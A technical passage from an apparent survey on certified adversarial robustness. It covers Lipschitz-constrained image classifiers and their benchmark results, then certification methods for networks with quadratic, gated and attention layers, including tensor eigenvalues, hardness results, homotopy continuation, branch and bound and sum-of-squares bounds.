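The slope of this function determines how strongly training pushes up each image's margin. With $m=0.2$ and $t=0.25$, the push on a misclassified image with margin $-0.3$ is 22 times as strong as the push on an image with margin 1. With $t=1$, it is only twice as strong. A high temperature therefore makes the network use more of its capacity on margins that are already large. This raises certified accuracy at large radii and lowers clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed images that the network classifies correctly.

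Other losses are designed more directly for a single radius. GloRo adds an extra class whose score is the highest rival score plus $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$. This class has the top score exactly when the image has no certificate at radius $\varepsilon$, so ordinary classification training also trains for certification. EMMA, which LipNeXt uses, adjusts the offset according to which rival classes have close scores on the current image.

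A constrained network cannot enlarge every margin at once, so Lai and colleagues reduce the loss on images that already have a large margin instead of rewarding still larger ones. Their logit annealing loss multiplies the cross-entropy by $(1-p)^\beta$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class after the offset and temperature are applied. This factor is close to zero for those images, which leaves more capacity for the rest. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the median certified radius was 0.258 with plain cross-entropy, 0.275 with the reward for large margins and 0.284 with annealing.

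How much these losses reduce clean accuracy depends on the radius. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained one 1-Lipschitz architecture on CIFAR-10 with two values of one loss parameter. With the first value, the loss ignored the overall scale of the scores, so it gave no incentive for a large margin. The network reached 93.2% clean accuracy but 0% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. With the second value, the loss depended on the scale, and the network reached 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy at the same radius. The layers were constrained in the same way in both cases, so the drop in clean accuracy came from training for larger margins.

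The data are part of the reason. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions along which CIFAR-10 images vary most. The remaining directions contain only 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on them still classified 85% of test images correctly. A robust network can hardly use such faint patterns, because a small perturbation erases them. The robust network's certified accuracy on the same data was 9%. The 16 strongest directions contain 72% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on them classified only 43% of test images correctly.

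### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

On most measures, BRONet and LipNeXt have the strongest published results for Lipschitz-constrained networks. The CIFAR-10 figures are percentages of test images, and the last three columns give certified accuracy at the stated Euclidean radius.

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
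| BRONet | 68 million | None | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | None | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | None | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 4 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

This is a large improvement on the curvature-trained networks of 2020, which certified at most 27% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5, slightly larger than the table's largest radius of 0.42. Without generated images, the larger LipNeXt has higher clean accuracy than the smaller one but lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. An older network, AOL, still has the highest certified accuracy without extra data at 108/255 (49.0%), but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

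ImageNet has 1,000 classes and is much harder.

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | None | 36/255 | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 2 million | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | None | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LipNeXt, trained for radius 1 | 2 billion | None | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

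At the small radius, adding 2 million generated images helped BRONet almost as much as using a network 23 times larger helps LipNeXt. At radius 1, the previous best figure Hu and colleagues report is 14.2%, for a network with 51 million parameters, so some of the improvement probably comes from size alone. The two LipNeXt rows describe separate networks, and the one trained for the larger radius has clean accuracy 16 points lower.

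On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues measured how network size affects certified accuracy at radius 1. Making a 32-layer network four times wider raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth helped up to 64 layers, but doubling to 128 brought no further gain. Training at this scale is feasible because the method needs little more than matrix multiplications and works in 16-bit arithmetic, although the low precision may make the computed norms inexact. On the same hardware, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million.

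### How much more data helps

Prach and Lampert trained networks on different-sized subsets of CIFAR-10 with total computation fixed. Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by about 5 percentage points. On MNIST, where certified accuracy is already high, it levels off as the training set grows. Increasing computation on the same data helped much less than adding data.

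Extrapolating this rate to generated images would overestimate the gain. Four million extra images enlarge the CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 about 80-fold, or a little over six doublings. At 5 points per doubling, that would add more than 30 points, but BRONet gained 7.7. Prach and Lampert also saw diminishing returns from generated images when the network stayed the same size, and suggest that image quality may be partly responsible.

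Robust learning can provably require far more data than ordinary learning. Suppose each input consists of 22 numbers, all 1 or $-1$, and a 23rd number that is tiny. The label is an arbitrary function of the first 22, and the sign of the tiny number always equals the label. A classifier can be accurate by using only that sign. But an attacker can set the tiny number to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the label of each of the 4 million patterns of the first 22 numbers separately. 50,000 training examples cover about 1% of these patterns, and the classifier can only guess the labels of the rest. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but no learning method can find it from so few examples.

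The best-known scaling study of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024). Brau and colleagues report that Bartoldson's team reached 74% robust accuracy with 300 million generated images, and estimated that closing most of the remaining gap to a plateau near 90% would take about a billion times more computation. That 74% is not comparable to LipNeXt's 81.7% because it is the share of images on which known attacks failed, not a certified figure. The allowed perturbations also differ, because Bartoldson's team limits the change to each pixel.

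A per-pixel limit of 8/255, a common choice, and a Euclidean limit of 36/255 each allow perturbations that the other excludes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length $\sqrt{3072}\times8/255=1.74$, twelve times the Euclidean limit. The Euclidean limit allows a single value to change by 36/255, which exceeds the per-pixel limit. A Euclidean certificate of 36/255 does imply a per-pixel certificate, but only for changes of up to 0.65/255.

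### Does the constraint cost expressive power?

A 1-Lipschitz network cannot represent every function, but in principle this need not be a serious handicap for a classifier. Suppose that images from two different classes are always at least a distance $D$ apart, and let $d_1(x)$ and $d_2(x)$ be the distances from an input $x$ to the nearest image of the first and second class. The function $(d_2(x) - d_1(x))/2$ is 1-Lipschitz, and it is at least $D/2$ on the first class and at most $-D/2$ on the second. Its sign therefore classifies every image correctly with a certified radius of at least $D/2$, and no classifier can do better on both images of the closest pair.

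It is less obvious whether a network made of constrained layers can represent such functions. With ReLU, even the absolute value is difficult. The formula $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ uses the input weights $(1,-1)$ and the output weights $(1,1)$, both of norm $\sqrt2$, and scaling both to norm 1 gives only $|x|/2$. MaxMin can represent $|x|$ exactly with weights of norm 1. The input weights $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ give the pair $x/\sqrt2$ and $-x/\sqrt2$, MaxMin puts the larger one first, and the output weights $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ return $|x|$.

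*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) generalizes this example. It introduces GroupSort, which sorts hidden values in groups and equals MaxMin for groups of two, and proves that networks with this activation can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. The proof uses a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which says that a family of 1-Lipschitz functions on a bounded, closed region can approximate all the others if it meets two conditions. The pointwise maximum and minimum of any two members must also be members, and for any two inputs and any pair of output values the Lipschitz limit allows, some member must take those values at those inputs. Sorting provides the first property directly. However, the result is for networks that limit the sum of absolute weights in each row of the later matrices, not the spectral norm of those matrices. The paper leaves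 open whether networks with spectral norm limits can also approximate all these functions, though its experiments found none that such networks failed to approximate.

ReLU also works in networks with residual layers. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study layers of the form

$$x\mapsto x-\tau W^T\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b),\qquad \|W\|\le1,\quad 0\le\tau\le2.$$

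The Jacobian of such a layer is $I-\tau W^TDW$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of slopes between 0 and 1. The Jacobian is symmetric with eigenvalues between $-1$ and 1, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz. With $\tau=2$, $b=0$ and the single row $W=(-1,1)/\sqrt2$, the layer swaps its two inputs if the second is larger, which is MaxMin.

Murari and colleagues prove that networks of these layers can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output, given enough width and depth. Their proof does not cover the usual implementation, where the first linear map has norm 1. It leaves that map unconstrained and requires only that the whole network be 1-Lipschitz, which is hard to enforce in practice. A second theorem covers a new architecture with explicit limits on all weights, which needs a width of only three more than the number of inputs. For several outputs, which a classifier with many classes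 needs, they show that approximating networks exist but not that these networks are themselves 1-Lipschitz. Training a separate network for each class would avoid this problem, but the difference of two 1-Lipschitz scores can then have a slope of 2 instead of $\sqrt2$, which makes the certified radius smaller for the same margin.

These theorems don't limit how large the network may need to be or show that training will find the right weights. Prach and Lampert tested whether trained networks can fit their data. Their earlier paper, *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023), proposed a more flexible activation on the assumption that fitting the training data was harder for these networks than generalizing from it. In the later experiments, a simple fully connected 1-Lipschitz network trained for 3,000 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set without augmentation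 reached almost 100% certified accuracy on that set at a radius of 1. It did much worse on test images at every radius. For CIFAR-10, the networks are therefore expressive enough to fit the training set, and the difficulty is generalization. ImageNet may be different, since wider networks still improve certified accuracy there.

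## Stacks of quadratic layers: why eigenvalues no longer suffice

Lipschitz-constrained training needs layers with a finite Lipschitz constant, but a quadratic layer does not have one over all inputs. This was not a problem with a single layer, because the eigenvalues of its interaction matrices give the exact radius. With a second quadratic layer, no single matrix describes the margin function.

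A small example will serve for most of this section. The first layer squares two inputs, $y_1=x_1^2$ and $y_2=x_2^2$, and the second multiplies the results. With an output weight of $-2$ and a bias of $\tfrac12$, the margin function is

$$f(x)=\tfrac12-2x_1^2x_2^2.$$

At the origin the margin is $\tfrac12$. The nearest boundary points are $(\pm0.707,\pm0.707)$, at distance 1. The gradient and Hessian at the origin are both zero, so they give no information about this distance.

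Each quadratic layer doubles the degree of the polynomial it receives, so two layers give degree 4 and $L$ layers give degree $2^L$. The coefficients of a quadratic form fit in a symmetric matrix, but those of a degree-4 form need a symmetric tensor of order 4, an array with four indices whose entries don't depend on the order of the indices. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, a quadratic form has 307,720 separate coefficients and a degree-4 form has about 16 billion.

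### What fails for tensors

Tensors also have eigenvectors. *Orthogonal Decomposition of Symmetric Tensors* (Robeva, 2014) treats a symmetric tensor of order $m$ as a polynomial $f$ whose terms all have degree $m$. A unit vector $v$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ if $\nabla f(v)=m\lambda v$. These vectors are the stationary points of a generalized Rayleigh quotient, $f(x)/\|x\|^m$, so the extreme values of $f$ on the unit sphere are still eigenvalues. But most of the properties that make matrix eigenvalues easy to find and use do not carry over to tensors.

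For a quadratic form, rotating to the eigenvectors removes all products of different variables. At degree 4 this usually fails because the forms without such products have too few parameters. A sum $\sum_i\lambda_i(v_i\cdot x)^4$ with perpendicular unit vectors $v_i$ has $n(n+1)/2$ free parameters. For three inputs that is 6, while a general degree-4 form has 15 coefficients. The form $x_1^2x_2^2$ from the example cannot be reduced to such a sum. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns it into $(u^2-v^2)^2/4$, which still contains the mixed term $u^2v^2$, and no other angle removes the mixed terms either.

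Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Orthogonal eigenvectors and singular vectors of tensors*, point out that a general symmetric tensor doesn't have a perpendicular set of $n$ eigenvectors. Even when such a set exists, its eigenvalues don't necessarily give the form's maximum on the unit sphere. For example, $x_1^2x_2^2$ has the perpendicular eigenvectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both with eigenvalue 0, but its maximum on the unit circle is $\tfrac14$.

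Even without mixed terms, the Rayleigh bound fails. Robeva's example $x_1^4+2x_2^4$ has coefficients 1 and 2, but its minimum on the unit circle is $\tfrac23$. The proof for matrices used a weighted average whose weights $a_i^2$ sum to 1, but here the weights are $a_i^4$, and their sum can be less than 1. The minimum occurs at an additional eigenvector, $(\sqrt2,1)/\sqrt3$, which lies between the axes.

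There can be a great many of these additional eigenvectors. Cartwright and Sturmfels (2010), in *The Number of Eigenvalues of a Tensor*, proved that a generic tensor of order $m\ge3$ in $n$ variables has

$$\frac{(m-1)^n-1}{m-2}$$

of them, counting complex ones and ignoring scale. For three variables a matrix has 3, an order-4 tensor 13 and an order-8 tensor 57. For 784 variables and order 4, the number is about $10^{374}$.

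The power method finds a matrix's largest eigenvalue without listing the others, but *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard* (Hillar and Lim, 2009) shows that no efficient method can do this for every tensor unless P equals NP. The proof encodes graph problems, such as whether a graph can be colored with three colors, as questions about tensor eigenvalues, and the problem remains hard for symmetric tensors. For order 4, it is NP-hard to decide whether the tensor's polynomial is ever negative. In a two-layer quadratic network without biases, this means deciding whether the rival class ever wins, which takes only a single eigenvalue when the network has one layer.

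Their hardness result for approximation covers only very precise answers, with a relative error of roughly $1/(2N^2)$ for a tensor of size $N$. It doesn't rule out a cruder bound that would still be useful for certification.

### A Euclidean ball no longer makes the problem easy

For one quadratic layer, exact certification was efficient in a Euclidean ball and NP-hard in a box. With two layers it is NP-hard in the ball too. Take a graph, give each vertex an input, let the first layer square the inputs, and let the second layer have one unit per edge:

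$$f(x)=K-2\sum_{\text{edges}}x_i^2x_j^2.$$

A 1965 theorem of Motzkin and Straus implies that the subtracted sum, including the factor 2, has a maximum of exactly $1-1/\omega$ over the unit ball around the origin. Here $\omega$ is the size of the largest clique, a set of vertices that are all joined to each other. The margin therefore stays positive throughout the ball if and only if $K>1-1/\omega$. Exact certification is NP-hard because an efficient exact certifier could find $\omega$ by testing different values of $K$, and finding the size of the largest clique is NP-hard. In the running example, the graph has a single edge, so $\omega=2$ and $K$ equals the threshold of $\tfrac12$.

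### How fast the slope grows

A certificate can still use a slope bound over a limited region. In one dimension this works perfectly. Squaring a number $L$ times gives $x^{2^L}$, whose Lipschitz constant for $|x|\le R$ is

$$2^L R^{\,2^L-1}.$$

With $L=3$ and $R=2$ this is $8\times2^7=1024$. Multiplying the layers' constants gives the same number. The first layer receives inputs up to 2 and has a slope of at most 4, the second receives inputs up to 4 and has a slope of at most 8, and the third receives inputs up to 16 and has a slope of at most 32. The product $4\times8\times32$ is exact because the input $x=2$ puts every layer at its steepest point.

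The constant depends heavily on the scale of the input. For the same three layers, it is 0.0625 at $R=0.5$ and 8 at $R=1$. This sensitivity is one reason to put normalization layers between quadratic ones.

In several dimensions, the layers need not be steepest at the same input or in the same direction. In the running example, the squaring layer has a slope of at most $2R$ in a ball of radius $R$ around the origin, and the product $2y_1y_2$ has a slope of at most $2R^2$ on the values it receives. Multiplying these bounds gives $4R^3$, but the network's maximum slope is $2R^3$. Both layers are steepest at $(R,0)$, but there the first stretches only changes in $x_1$ and the second responds only to changes in $y_2$, so the slope of the whole network is zero at that point.

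The layer-by-layer bound gets much looser with depth. It is 8 times too large if we square the inputs twice before multiplying them, and 128 times too large if we square them three times.

A slope bound that grows quickly with $R$ also wastes radius when we apply the maximum slope to the whole path. Let $L(s)$ bound the gradient's length everywhere within distance $s$ of the input $x$. The margin at distance $r$ is then at least

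$$f(x)-\int_0^r L(s)\,ds,$$

which is never worse than $f(x)-r\,L(r)$ and takes hardly any extra computation.

| Calculation at the origin for $\tfrac12-2x_1^2x_2^2$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer slope, maximum over the ball | 0.59 |
| Exact maximum curvature over the ball | 0.64 |
| Exact slope, maximum over the ball | 0.71 |
| Layer-by-layer slope, integrated | 0.84 |
| Exact slope, integrated | 1.00 |

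The exact maximum slope is easy to find for this polynomial, but for a general stack it is another hard maximization problem.

### Counting the candidates for the nearest boundary point

Alexandr and colleagues also count critical points for stacks of layers. Their networks raise each hidden unit to a power instead of multiplying two linear maps. When the power is two, these layers are equivalent to bilinear layers up to a factor of two in width, since $ab=\tfrac14\big((a+b)^2-(a-b)^2\big)$.

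The critical points are the boundary points from which the line back to the input is perpendicular to the boundary. Their number for a generic input, including complex ones, is the Euclidean distance degree. For $L$ squaring layers at least as wide as the input, with generic weights and biases, it is

$$D\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(D-1)^i,\qquad D=2^L.$$

For $n$ inputs, there are $2n$ critical points with one layer and $2(3^n-1)$ with two. Three inputs give 6 critical points with one layer, 52 with two and 456 with three. Eight inputs give 16, 13,120 and about 7.7 million.

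Narrow layers reduce the number. Alexandr and colleagues give a formula for networks in which every hidden layer after the first has width 1, and they computed several intermediate cases numerically.

| Inputs | Hidden widths | If later layers had width 1 | Computed | If all layers were wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 2 | 12 | 36 | 52 |
| 4 | 4, 2 | 16 | 64 | 160 |
| 4 | 4, 3 | 16 | 128 | 160 |
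| 5 | 5, 3 | 20 | 260 | 484 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 2 | 24 | 168 | 456 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 2 | 24 | 328 | 456 |

When the first layer is a bottleneck of width 1, everything after it is a function $G$ of one number, $P(x)$, which is quadratic in the input. The boundary consists of the surfaces $P(x)=\lambda_j$, where the $\lambda_j$ are the values of $P(x)$ at which the margin is zero. Along any path from the input to the boundary, the first $\lambda_j$ that $P$ reaches is the closest one above or below its starting value, so solving two trust-region problems gives the exact radius, however many layers follow.

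This count measures the work for a method that finds every critical point, but a large count doesn't prove that the problem is hard. To show that wide networks reach the maximum count, Alexandr and colleagues use the boundary $\sum_j\lambda_jx_j^4=C$ for two layers. If all $\lambda_j$ and $C$ are positive and the rival wins inside this surface, the rival's region is convex. Finding the point in that region closest to an input outside it is then a convex problem, which standard solvers handle quickly, even though there are still $2(3^n-1)$ critical points. The evidence for hardness comes from encoding other hard problems, such as the clique problem, as instances of this one.

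### Finding every critical point

Alexandr and colleagues' exact algorithm solves the equations for the critical points by homotopy continuation, which gradually turns an easy system of equations into the one to be solved.

1. For each rival class, write down the conditions that $z$ is on the boundary and that $z-x$ is parallel to the gradient there.
2. Choose a starting system whose solutions are known, and mix the two systems with a weight that moves from 0 to 1. A random complex factor in the mixture keeps the solution paths from colliding, with probability 1.
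3. Follow every path in small steps. Each step moves along the path's tangent and then corrects the result with Newton's method.
4. Keep the real solutions at the end. The smallest distance to any of them, over all rivals, is the radius.

The researchers tested the algorithm on small networks with 8 inputs and 6 or 10 hidden units. It took 0.03 to 0.06 seconds per input on squaring networks and 4.5 to 5.8 seconds on cubing networks. The test set included 80 inputs for which the researchers had trained a successful perturbation into the network, and the algorithm correctly did not certify any of them.

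If a lost path leads to the nearest boundary point, the reported radius is too large. Comparing the number of solutions found with the known Euclidean distance degree helps detect lost paths. The equations also miss boundary points where the gradient of the margin function is zero. For example, two bilinear layers with biases can compute the margin function $x_2^2-x_1^3$. For the input $(-1,0)$, the nearest boundary point is the origin, at distance 1, but the gradient vanishes there. The equations have no real solution, so the printed algorithm would certify every radius. Generic weights avoid such points, so this problem matters mainly for networks that are hand-built or have special structure.

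Most critical points are not real, so they can't be the nearest boundary point. For a random network with a single, infinitely wide hidden layer and activation $t^d$, Alexandr and colleagues prove that the expected number of real critical points grows at most like $d^{n/2}$ for a fixed number of inputs $n$, while the number of complex ones grows like $d^n$. With one input, the expected number of real critical points is exactly $d/\sqrt{2d-1}$, or about 1.5 for $d=4$, compared with 4 complex ones. The corresponding result for deep networks is still open. Homotopy continuation cannot exploit the smaller number directly, because its paths run through complex values and we only learn which solutions are real at the end.

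### Simplified attention

Alexandr and colleagues also counted critical points for lightning self-attention, a transformer attention layer without the softmax. For an input matrix $X$ with one column per token, it computes $VX(X^TAX)$, so every output is a cubic polynomial in the entries of $X$. They added a two-class linear classifier and varied the number of tokens, the dimension of each token's vector, the rank of $A$ and the number of rows of $V$.

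| Entries in $X$ | Fewest critical points | Most critical points | Generic cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 39 | 45 |
| 6 | 7 | 143 | 189 |
| 8 | 7 | 479 | 765 |
| 9 | 7 | 895 | 1,533 |
| 10 | 7 | 1,155 | 3,069 |

Very restricted layers have the smallest counts. When $A$ has rank 1 and $V$ has one row, the boundary depends on only a few combinations of the inputs. If each token is also a single number, the count stays at 7 regardless of the number of tokens. For a fixed input size, longer token vectors generally raise the count more than additional tokens do.

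For these computations, the researchers started from one known solution and moved the weights and the input around closed loops, which carries one solution to another, until no new solutions appeared. They used this method because when the program followed as many paths as a generic cubic would need, most ran off to infinity, and the resulting numerical trouble made it drop valid solutions. The stopping rule is a heuristic, so the counts are reliable experimental results, but the method alone doesn't prove that the list is complete.

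### Branch and bound

Exact answers are possible for somewhat larger networks if the method can discard most of the input region without finding its critical points. The branch-and-bound method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues does this when the change to each pixel is limited. It gave nearly complete answers for one-layer networks and also applies to deeper ones. In their polynomial networks, each layer multiplies the previous hidden vector entry by entry by a linear function of the original input and adds the previous vector to the result, so the degree grows by one per layer instead of doubling.

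For a quadratic margin function, the size of the term that makes it convex followed from one matrix. At higher degree the Hessian varies, so the method bounds it over the whole box:

1. Compute a range for every hidden unit from the ranges of the pixels. The range of a product extends from the smallest to the largest of the four products of the factors' endpoints.
2. Apply the same rules to the formula for the Hessian, which gives a range for each of its entries.
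3. Build a matrix from the midpoints of these ranges, and subtract from each diagonal entry half the total width of the ranges in its row. No Hessian in the box has an eigenvalue below the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix.
4. Let $\rho$ be the matrix's spectral norm, and let $l_i$ and $u_i$ be the limits of pixel $i$. Minimize the convex function $f(z)+\tfrac\rho2\sum_i(z_i-l_i)(z_i-u_i)$ to get a lower bound on the margin.
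5. If neither this bound nor an attack settles the question, split the box across its widest side and repeat.

The subtraction in step 3 works because subtracting this matrix from any possible Hessian leaves a symmetric matrix in which each diagonal entry is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Such a matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Using $\rho$ in step 4 is safe but can make the bound looser than necessary, since a large positive eigenvalue also raises $\rho$. The paper estimates $\rho$ with the power method, so a careful implementation needs a margin for error.

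They compared the method with two ways of propagating bounds layer by layer. Plain intervals treat the factors of a product as independent, so for $x$ between $-1$ and 1 they bound $x\cdot x$ between $-1$ and 1, although it is never negative. Zonotopes, polytopes that record linear relations between units, lose less precision. The table gives percentages of test images, and the last column is an upper limit from successful attacks.

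| Dataset and per-pixel limit | Degree | Clean accuracy | Intervals | Zonotopes | Branch and bound | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.026 | 4 | 98.6 | 0 | 59.7 | 92.9 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2 | 63.5 | 0 | 1.4 | 25.4 | 27.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 4 | 62.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 16.5 | 30.5 |
| STL-10, 1/255 | 4 | 38.1 | 0 | 14.7 | 21.7 | 21.9 |

For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, about 2% of images remain undecided at degree 2 and 14% at degree 4. Abad Rocamora and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not scale to high degrees. They compared the tightness of the bounds only up to degree 7, and three stacked quadratic layers have degree 8. At high degrees and large perturbations, even plain interval bounds came closer to the true minimum, probably because the estimated curvature had grown so large. Research on this approach has continued. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier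 alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a general-purpose verifier, cites a 2025 paper that extends branch and bound to general nonlinearities.

### Sums of squares

Semidefinite programs offer a way to bound a polynomial without splitting the region. For one quadratic layer, the S-lemma needed a single number $\mu$. For higher degrees, a polynomial $\sigma$ takes its place. To prove that $f(x+\delta)\ge t$ for all $\|\delta\|\le r$, one looks for polynomials $\theta$ and $\sigma$ that are sums of squares and satisfy

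$$f(x+\delta)-t=\theta(\delta)+\sigma(\delta)\,(r^2-\|\delta\|^2).$$

Inside the ball nothing on the right-hand side can be negative. In the running example, with $x=0$, $r=1$ and $t=0$,

$$\tfrac12-2\delta_1^2\delta_2^2=\tfrac12(\delta_1^2-\delta_2^2)^2+\tfrac12(1+\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2)(1-\delta_1^2-\delta_2^2).$$

This one line proves the exact radius of 1, and anyone can check it by expanding both sides.

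A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it is a quadratic form in products of variables, with a matrix that has no negative eigenvalues. The search for $\theta$, $\sigma$ and the largest $t$ is therefore a semidefinite program. *A Sublevel Moment-SOS Hierarchy for Polynomial Optimization* (Chen, Lasserre and colleagues, 2021) describes how allowing higher degrees in $\theta$ and $\sigma$ gives a sequence of lower bounds that converges to the true minimum. Generically, the sequence reaches the minimum after finitely many steps, but the matrices soon become too large. At order $k$ the main matrix has $\binom{n+k}{k}$ rows, and a polynomial of degree $2k$ needs at least order $k$. For an MNIST image, two quadratic layers require 308,505 rows and three require about 16 billion.

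Treating the hidden units as additional variables keeps the matrix small. Each layer's equation is then quadratic, and the lowest-order program suffices, as in the work of Raghunathan and colleagues on ReLU networks. For two quadratic layers with 784 inputs and 100 units in the first, the matrix has 885 rows. However, the bound is looser, and how loose it is depends on which other constraints on the hidden units the program includes. In the running example, the program has no finite lower bound if it contains only the equations $y_i=\delta_i^2$ and the limit on $\|\delta\|$. Adding the ranges $0\le y_i\le1$, in the form $y_i(1-y_i)\ge0$, gives a lower bound of $-\tfrac12$ on the margin. Adding $(y_1+y_2)^2\le1$, which also follows from the limit on $\|\delta\|$, raises the bound to the exact value of 0.

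Chen and colleagues make such additions systematic. They start from the lowest-order program and add the next order's conditions only for selected small groups of variables, whose size and number the user chooses to fit the available memory. In their tests, which included robustness certification and Lipschitz constants of neural networks, this gave bounds significantly closer to the best known values than the lowest-order program did, on problems where the full next order was intractable.

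## Multiplicative gates and attention: why no global bound exists and what replaces it

Current language models rarely use purely quadratic layers. Their feed-forward layers are mostly gated, meaning one factor of each product passes through a smooth activation, and their attention layers multiply the vectors of different words. Neither kind of layer is a polynomial, so sum-of-squares methods don't apply directly. Like quadratic layers, both lack a global Lipschitz constant, so a certificate needs a limit on the size of each layer's input.

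### The slope of a gated layer

Write a gated layer as

$$G(x)=P\,[(Wx)\odot s(Vx)],$$

where $W$ is the value matrix, $V$ the gate matrix and $s$ the activation. In SwiGLU, $s(t)=t\,\sigma(t)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid. By the product rule, a small change $h$ in the input changes the output by about

$$DG(x)\,h=P\,[\,s(Vx)\odot(Wh)+(Wx)\odot s'(Vx)\odot(Vh)\,].$$

Both terms can grow with $x$, the first through $s(Vx)$ and the second through $Wx$. For the single unit $x_1s(x_2)$, the gradient is $(s(x_2),\,x_1s'(x_2))$. At the input $(1000,0)$ this is $(0,500)$. With the second entry held at 0, the gradient's length grows in proportion to the first entry, so no global constant exists.

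A multiplicative unit can have an unbounded slope even if its gate stays between 0 and 1. For example, the slope of $x_1\sigma(x_2)$ is at least $|x_1|/4$ wherever $x_2=0$, so it grows without limit as $|x_1|$ grows. The exception is a unit whose two factors depend on the same direction, such as $t\,\sigma(t)$. Its slope never exceeds 1.1, because the sigmoid is almost flat wherever $|t|$ is large.

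For inputs of length at most $R$, a bound follows in three steps:

1. Multiplying entry by entry by a fixed vector is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix, whose spectral norm is its largest absolute entry.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no entry of $Wx$ exceeds $\|W\|_{\text{row}}\|x\|$, where the row norm $\|W\|_{\text{row}}$ is the length of the longest row. The same holds for $s(Vx)$ with $\|V\|_{\text{row}}$, because $|s(t)|\le|t|$.
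3. The other factors, $Wh$ and $Vh$, are at most $\|W\|\,\|h\|$ and $\|V\|\,\|h\|$ long.

Together,

$$\|DG(x)\|\le C\|x\|\le CR,\qquad C=\|P\|\,\big(1.1\,\|W\|_{\text{row}}\|V\|+\|V\|_{\text{row}}\|W\|\big).$$

Each term multiplies the row norm of one matrix by the spectral norm of the other. Using two spectral norms would also give a valid bound, but a looser one, since no row is longer than the spectral norm. For a $1024\times256$ matrix whose singular values are all 1, the rows have an average squared length of $1/4$. If they are equally long, the row norm is 0.5 and the bound is half as large as with two spectral norms.

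To certify a margin function $f$, replace $\|P\|$ by the length of the vector $u$ that combines the hidden units. Moving a distance $r$ away from $x$ lowers the margin by at most $C(\|x\|r+r^2/2)$, the integral of the slope bound along the way. This gives the certified radius

$$r=\sqrt{\|x\|^2+2f(x)/C}-\|x\|.$$

For $f(x)=1-x_1s(x_2)$ at the origin, $C=2.1$ and the certified radius is 0.98, while the true distance is 1.62.

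### What carries over from the quadratic case

A SwiGLU unit equals the corresponding bilinear unit times a sigmoid, because $(w\cdot x)\,s(v\cdot x)=\sigma(v\cdot x)\,(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x)$. The margin function is therefore

$$f(x)=\sum_a u_a\,\sigma(v_a\cdot x)\,(w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x),$$

and without the sigmoids it would be $x^TQx$, with the interaction matrix $Q$ of the bilinear layer. Replacing $x$ by $-x$ leaves each product unchanged and turns each sigmoid $\sigma$ into $1-\sigma$. Hence, at every input,

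$$f(x)+f(-x)=x^TQx.$$

At least one of the two outputs must then be at least half as large as $x^TQx$ in absolute value. Guy Dar proved this in *Appendix to "Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc."* for inputs whose length tends to infinity. In that limit, every sigmoid tends to 0 or 1, and $-x$ switches on the units that $x$ switches off. The identity shows that the result doesn't require long inputs.

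The bilinear layer from the earlier examples computes $x^TQx=3x_1^2-x_2^2$. Its SwiGLU version gives 1.46 at $(1,1)$ and 0.54 at $(-1,-1)$. These sum to 2, the bilinear layer's output at either point. So if $q$ is a leading eigenvector of $Q$, either $q$ or $-q$ is also a strong direction for the SwiGLU layer. Dar notes that the SwiGLU layer may have stronger directions that are not among the eigenvectors of $Q$.

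A gated margin function can have strong directions even when $Q$, the matrix of its bilinear counterpart, is zero. For example, $x_1s(x_2)-x_2s(x_1)$, where $s$ is the SiLU function, has the bilinear counterpart $x_1x_2-x_2x_1=0$, but it equals $-8.1$ at $(-3,3)$. The two bilinear terms always cancel, but at this point the gating nearly eliminates the second term and leaves the first almost unchanged.

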